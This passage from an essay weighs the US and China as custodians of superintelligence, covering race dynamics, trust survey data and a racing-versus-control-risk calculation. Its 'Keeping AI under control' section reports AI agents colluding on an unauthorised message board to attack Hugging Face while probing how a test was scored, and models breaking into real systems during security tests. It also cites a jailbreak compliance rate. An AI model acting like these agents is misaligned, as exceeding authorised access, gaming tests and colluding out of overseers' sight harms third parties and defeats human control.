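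The Party's own position is harder to read than those of companies and scholars. On 16 November an article in its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same post says the Chinese AI company Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, and judges that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

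Chinese companies have probably joined the race to AGI without the Chinese state committing itself to winning a race to superintelligence. That may change, because a government can take over a company once it understands what the company has. The companies' ambitions may therefore matter more than the state's current plans.

American policy could also speed up the change. When Washington published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. The same language weakens safety rules in the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes politicians presenting AI as a contest for national survival and then cutting back whatever might slow it down. The atomic bomb is a precedent. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised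 AGI Project*, several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that the bomb had been developed hastily because of mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. The paper adds that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI before.

Evidence that China is not racing to build superintelligence weakens the argument that the United States must hurry to keep China from controlling it. But that evidence does not improve China's record in Xinjiang or Hong Kong, and a state that is not competing eagerly can still be a poor custodian.

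### Keeping AI under control

In 2026 the leading American companies repeatedly failed to contain their own systems. The attack on Hugging Face in July was the largest known case. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how their test was scored.

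Other companies had similar trouble. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed signs that the targets were real, and that both the models and the set-up were at fault. Meta's and Google's models also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

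Some of these failures stayed hidden from the people they affected. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

This doesn't show that Chinese companies are more competent. The American cases became public largely because companies disclosed them and let outsiders investigate. Chinese companies might have had similar incidents without disclosing them, or might have had fewer because their models are weaker.

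The available evidence on safety work in China is not encouraging. According to Anthropic's policy paper, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The paper also cites a test by the US government's AI testing centre, in which a DeepSeek model from 2025 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic and the testing centre both have an interest in these results. The jailbreak test also measures resistance to misuse by people, not whether a system will escape its developer's control.

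Chorzempa says Chinese companies expect to borrow American solutions to the hard problems of alignment and security. That may be sensible for a follower if the Americans find the solutions and publish them. This approach would fail if a Chinese company developed dangerously capable AI first, or if American companies kept their methods secret to protect their lead.

The United States is ahead in safety research and disclosure, but it has also had more known accidents. Neither country has shown that it can control superintelligence, which would be much more capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

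### Whom people trust

People outside both countries would have to live with the first state's decisions, and most of them trust neither. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries, not including China, whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. The sample included 28,333 people outside the United States and a separate group of Americans. The figures are medians across countries.

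| | Trust it to regulate AI | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Trust varied widely between countries. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, while most Europeans did not. More people trusted than distrusted China in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, but only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese trusted it. In most countries, younger people were more favourable to China. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trusted it, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

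Among Americans, 44% trusted their own government and 47% did not. Republicans trusted it more than Democrats did, by 54% to 36%. A change of president might well reverse that gap.

The survey is a poor guide to which government deserves trust. People who liked a country in general tended to trust it on AI. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Pew also asked about regulation, which is a much smaller responsibility than control of superintelligence, and asked before the events of 2026. The European Union may have done best partly because it is known for making rules and has no leading AI companies to favour. But the survey is good evidence about whether people would consent to a state having that control. Most of the world would at first doubt a state that claimed to be acting for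 humanity, and would doubt China more than the United States.

### What follows from a ranking

It is consistent to believe that no state is reliable enough to hold superintelligence alone, that some states would be worse custodians than others, and that their ranking could change before anyone builds it. These conclusions are easy to confuse, and people who accept one often argue as though they had to reject the others.

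No state is reliable enough to have sole control of superintelligence, because too much would depend on its keeping its promises. A government that kept 80% of its important promises would be a good partner by historical standards, but if it alone held a decisive strategic advantage, there would be a one in five chance of a betrayal that nobody could reverse. Outsiders cannot put the figure for the United States much above 80%, because it has abandoned many agreements and its limits on the president have weakened quickly. They have even less evidence by which to judge China.

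An abuse is much more likely to come to light in time in the United States than in China, so the United States is still the less bad of the two. Its advantage is much smaller on keeping treaties, and China has the better record on recent wars.

How much a difference in reliability between states matters depends on how much acting on it would raise the risk of losing control of the AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that State A would use superintelligence acceptably 80% of the time and State B 60%. If neither races, each is equally likely to build it first, so the winner is 70% reliable on average. If there is also a 10% chance of losing control of the AI, the chance of a good outcome is 0.70 × 0.90, or 63%. Now suppose A races and becomes 90% likely to win. The winner's average reliability rises to 78%, but racing also makes a loss of control more likely. Racing improves the chance of a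 good outcome only if the risk of losing control stays below about 19%. If A were instead 75% reliable and B 65%, that risk would have to stay below about 15%.

Even someone sure that America would be the better custodian could oppose a race if they thought hurrying would double the danger. They could also favour American leadership in a joint project, or a treaty with stricter inspections for the more secretive state.

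Which states are more reliable can change within a few years. The United States lost more than a quarter of its democracy score in two years, and some forecasters expect superintelligence in about as long. The United States could recover, as Poland and Brazil have partly done, or decline further. China could change too, since Xi is in his seventies and has no obvious successor. The Soviet Union went from hiding an anthrax leak to withdrawing tank divisions from Eastern Europe in less than ten years, largely because it had a new leader. A plan that takes five years to give one country a lasting lead could therefore benefit a very different government from the one its supporters expected.
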